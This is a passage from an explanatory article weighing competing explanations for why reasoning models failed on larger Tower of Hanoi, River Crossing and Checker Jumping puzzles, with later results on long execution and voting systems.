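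Gemini also had little trouble when the boat held two people, a version of the puzzle that can be solved for at most three pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed at three pairs with the same boat. Claude's collapse at that size was real, but it was not a limit on reasoning models in general, even in 2025.

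## What the collapse shows: competing explanations

Output limits and unsolvable puzzles do not explain why the models failed at eight disks or three pairs. Researchers have proposed four other explanations: a general limit on reasoning, small errors that add up over many moves, a tendency to avoid long answers when no tools are available, and unfamiliarity with some of the puzzles. More than one may be right, and a model may fail at different puzzles for different reasons.

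### A general limit on reasoning

Shojaee and colleagues write that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". On this view, a model with a general method for Tower of Hanoi would apply it to eight disks as well as to five.

Gary Marcus drew a stronger conclusion in BLOG@CACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, calling the study "pretty devastating to LLMs". He has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. On this view, success with four disks can make a model appear to have found a general solution when it has not. Marcus concluded that models such as Claude and o3 had only a remote chance of leading to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

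Marcus then answered the main objections in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. One was that people also fail at eight disks. Marcus replied that people build machines to do what they cannot do themselves, and that calculators don't make arithmetical errors. Another was that larger models might succeed. Marcus accepted that they might, but replied that nobody can tell in advance at which problem size a given model will fail, so users have to test everything. This is a good argument about reliability but a weaker one about reasoning, since a person who can multiply three-digit numbers mentally but not six-digit ones still understands multiplication.

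Mirzadeh told Marcus in a message that the Apple team was not comparing limited models with unlimited humans. Mirzadeh cited the models' written reasoning, from which the team concluded that "their process is not logical and intelligent", and an experiment in which the models did no better when given the solution method.

In that experiment, the researchers added the standard method to the Tower of Hanoi instructions as pseudocode, an outline of a program. The models still collapsed at about the same number of disks. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, because devising a method should take much more computation than following one.

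The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025), was not surprised, because the method appears repeatedly in training data and so the models already knew it. Lawrence Chan of METR gave the same explanation.

To meet this objection, the Apple team repeated the test with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again saw no meaningful improvement. But the pseudocode for Checker Jumping only describes how to try possible moves one after another and back up after a dead end, so the model still had to search for the solution. Only the Tower of Hanoi test separates following a method from finding one. In that test, the models had the method and still made mistakes carrying it out, which is compatible with both a general limit on reasoning and ordinary slips in a long calculation.

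Chan also rejected inferring a general limit from four puzzles. An experimenter can enlarge a toy problem until almost any solver fails, and Chan doubted that he could write out 1,023 moves by hand without an error himself. Models that fail at this can still explain the method and write a program to carry it out. For Chan, a convincing case would need a mathematical proof or a strong empirical trend, and a reason to expect the limit to survive further research.

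Marcus argues that the results on the four puzzles agree with those of dozens of earlier studies. Together, they are strong evidence that the models of the time were unreliable on long or unfamiliar problems, but more examples of failure cannot show that the failures are permanent.

### Small errors that add up

A solver that rarely makes mistakes can still fail at a long task. If each move is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of making n correct moves is p^n. A p of 99.73% gives a 50% chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which takes 255 moves. The same p gives 71% at seven disks, 25% at nine and 6% at ten, so accuracy falls steeply even though the model is equally reliable on each move. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) criticises the Apple team for not comparing its results with such a baseline.

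The baseline fits some of the Tower of Hanoi results. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the success rate. DeepSeek-R1 solved eight disks 18% of the time, so the baseline predicts about 3% at nine disks. At that rate, 25 attempts would all fail more than 40% of the time.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell too fast to be explained by a constant error rate per move. According to BLOG@CACM, it was a little under 80% at seven disks and almost zero at eight. The eight-disk solution takes about twice as many moves, so even if accuracy were only 50% at seven disks, a constant error rate would give about 25% at eight, and the chance of 25 straight failures would be less than one in a thousand. Either Claude's individual moves became less reliable on the larger puzzle, or it approached the puzzle differently.

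Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also propose accumulated error as an alternative to a collapse of reasoning, but they found that treating the errors as independent fit their data badly. They attribute the errors to attention, the mechanism a language model uses to select the earlier tokens that matter for the next one. They suppose that each token in a long, repetitive text distorts attention slightly, that these distortions reinforce one another, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total distortion passes a threshold.

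Their formula for accuracy depends on task length, c, and two numbers fitted to the data: a noise rate, r, and the number of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong, q. When q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). The table applies both formulas to Tower of Hanoi as an illustration, with c as the number of moves and accuracy set to 50% at eight disks.

| Disks | Moves | Independent errors | Errors that reinforce one another (q = 2) |
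|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 71% | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 25% | 16% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% | 4% |

Reinforcing errors produce a steeper drop, closer to what people mean by a collapse. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with R1 and two Gemini models, using about 200,000 prompts. The formula generally fitted the results well, but it deviated systematically in some cases and failed completely in one. A good fit is modest evidence for the proposed mechanism, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can match many kinds of gradual failure.

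Shojaee and colleagues reply to a related objection, that random sampling spoils long answers, with a test at temperature zero, in which R1's accuracy at eight disks fell from 18.2% to zero. This does not answer the argument about accumulated error, because the model's most probable token can still be wrong at temperature zero. Suppose that a model prefers the correct move at 254 of the 255 steps, but at the remaining step it prefers a wrong move and gives the correct one a probability of 40%. The model would fail every time at temperature zero, whereas random sampling would get it past that step in 40% of attempts.

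An accumulation of occasional slips is a poor explanation for River Crossing, however. The puzzle with three pairs takes 11 trips, and the first mistake came as early as the fourth. A model that succeeded only 5% of the time would have to get each trip wrong about 24% of the time, almost 90 times the error rate in the eight-disk example.

### Later tests of long execution

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studies execution separately, using a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words, then a series of words whose numbers it has to keep a running total of. Most of the models were almost perfectly accurate on the first step, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B without thinking, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

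If errors are independent and a model gets each step right with probability p, it can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. For s = 50%, this gives about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. A small gain in accuracy per step can therefore shift the collapse to problems that need many more steps.

In practice, accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues found that one cause was errors in the record of earlier turns. When they inserted more wrong totals into that record, the models made more new errors. Thinking removed this effect in the Qwen3 models. A single wrong move is enough to fail a Tower of Hanoi attempt, and the effect can explain the first wrong move only if the model has already made mistakes in its reasoning.

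Reasoning models could also handle much longer sums in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not reliably add more than six numbers, while R1 managed more than 100. At a required accuracy of 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. These results suggest that how long a model can execute a task before failing depends heavily on the model. But addition is less demanding than Tower of Hanoi, because a model can add numbers in any order or in groups, whereas each move in the puzzle depends on the position left by the last.

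In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small standard model, and asked for one move at a time. Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no other history. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and kept sampling until one move led every other by three votes.

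Suppose each answer gives the right move with probability p and otherwise gives the same wrong move. If answers are sampled until one move leads by k votes, that move is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). At 99.9% accuracy per answer, a million moves without voting would almost certainly include an error. With a required lead of three votes and independent errors, the chance of getting all million moves right is about 99.9%.

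Meyerson and colleagues also found that adding disks barely changed the error rate per move. Individual moves are therefore no harder in a large tower, and the difficulty lies in producing a long series of them. But the researchers supplied the strategy, and their software passed the position from one request to the next, so the model didn't have to find a method or keep track of a long solution.

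Errors in Checker Jumping are less evenly spread across moves. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy and again asked for one move at a time. Most moves were almost always right, but a few were wrong more than half the time, so extra votes on those moves only confirmed the mistake. With voting on each move, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 16 checkers of each colour in 96% of runs but never solved it with 15. A simple limit on puzzle size would not produce that pattern. The difficult moves also varied between models, which suggests that the difficulty depends more on how each model works than on the puzzle.

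### Avoiding long answers and working without tools

A model may also fail because it does not try to write the whole solution. Goedecke gave DeepSeek-R1 some of the Apple prompts. With ten disks, R1 worked out that the solution had 1,023 moves, wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible" and looked for a shortcut. Goedecke argues that large puzzles therefore test whether a model can invent a shortcut rather than whether it can carry out the method. Chan saw similar behavior in Claude 3.7 Sonnet at nine or more disks. Claude wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed the wrong moves without working through the algorithm.

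The economist Kevin Bryan, whom thezvi quotes in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, attributes this to reinforcement learning, which trains models to give an approximate answer or a rule of thumb when a full solution would take too long. This would explain why thinking tokens fell on large towers. It could also explain why Claude's accuracy dropped faster between seven and eight disks than it would with a constant error rate, although Chan described the behaviour only with nine or more disks.

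The evidence consists of a few informal tests, all on Tower of Hanoi. Goedecke later accepted that the best counter-argument is that models failed earlier on the other puzzles, which need far fewer moves. A model is unlikely to look for a shortcut when the full answer takes only 11 trips.

Khan and colleagues at Pfizer attribute the collapse to a lack of tools. In their tests, OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve River Crossing with five pairs and a three-person boat in text alone, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With access to Python, it solved that puzzle. It typically wrote a breadth-first search, which checks every position reachable in one trip, then in two, and so on until it finds the goal.

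They put more weight on a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. On this puzzle, o4-mini used Python to test its first plan, found that it failed and switched to one that worked. GPT-4o, a standard model, also had Python but carried out a faulty plan without noticing the fault. This puzzle is less useful for comparison with the text-only failures, because the larger boat allows a simple repeating pattern, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 100 pairs with such a boat without tools. The five-pair puzzle is the fairer test, since only the tools changed. The evidence for both puzzles comes from individual conversations rather than repeated trials.

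Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools would hide what they wanted to test. Programs for these puzzles are widely available, so a model could reproduce one without understanding the problem, much as a student could use software to answer an exam question on integration. This is a good reason to forbid tools in a test of unaided execution. They also question how a model that cannot reliably carry out steps by itself could write complex code, but o4-mini wrote a working search for a puzzle it could not solve unaided. GPT-4o's failure supports part of their argument, because access to Python did not make up for a bad plan.

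### Familiarity from training

None of this explains why models could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of larger River Crossing puzzles. They add that search cannot be the only difficulty, because there are far fewer possible 11-trip sequences for three pairs in River Crossing than 255-move sequences for eight disks in Tower of Hanoi.

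That comparison assumes the models search in both puzzles. A solver who knows the Tower of Hanoi method does not need to search, however many move sequences are possible. In River Crossing, a solver without a memorised answer has to try different crossings and check the rule after each one. A long puzzle with a known method can therefore be easier than a short one without one.

Chan also disputed that the three-pair puzzle is rare. Solutions are easy to find online, including on Wikipedia, under the names "jealous husbands" and "missionaries and cannibals". Chan found that the models seemed to do much better when the prompt used one of those names instead of actors and agents. Sometimes the final answer was correct even though the written reasoning had not reached it, which suggests that the models had memorized the solution. Chan gave no success rates, so the result is only preliminary,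 but the test is well designed because it changes only the wording of the puzzle.

If this finding holds up, it supports a version of the paper's explanation in which the puzzle's wording matters as well as its size. It also gives some support to Marcus, because a model that fully understood the rules should be able to solve the puzzle without its familiar name.

### What results from 2026 can refute

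In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026) that Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. The proof has 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). The same month, METR's "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" reported that public models could complete, about half the time, some tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

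Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, so Claude could not have copied the proof from its training data. This is strong evidence against the view that reasoning models can handle only problems close to ones they have seen. It also counts heavily against a fundamental barrier in the 2025 approach, provided the newer models still work in broadly the same way.

The proof does not show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1 reasoned well in 2025, or that a newer model could write out hundreds of simple moves unaided. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, according to remarks that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). Lean also rejects faulty steps, so a mistake did not have to ruin the proof, whereas a single wrong move ruined an answer in the Apple test. Marcus could claim the proof as support,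 since he has long argued for combining neural networks with symbolic systems such as code and logic. He had already called the models' success at solving the puzzles with code "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI".

Pushkin and Abbé ran the closest test of whether the original finding still holds for newer models, including GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced. To handle the difficult moves in Checker Jumping, their system sampled the model's next move several times. If the answers differed, it had the model plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then took a vote among the plans. With this system, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. The models in the Apple study had collapsed at four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves.

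The improvement is large, but the test used a newer model, gave it a strategy, and added separate requests and voting. A direct comparison would test a late-2026 model with the original instructions, a single attempt and no tools.
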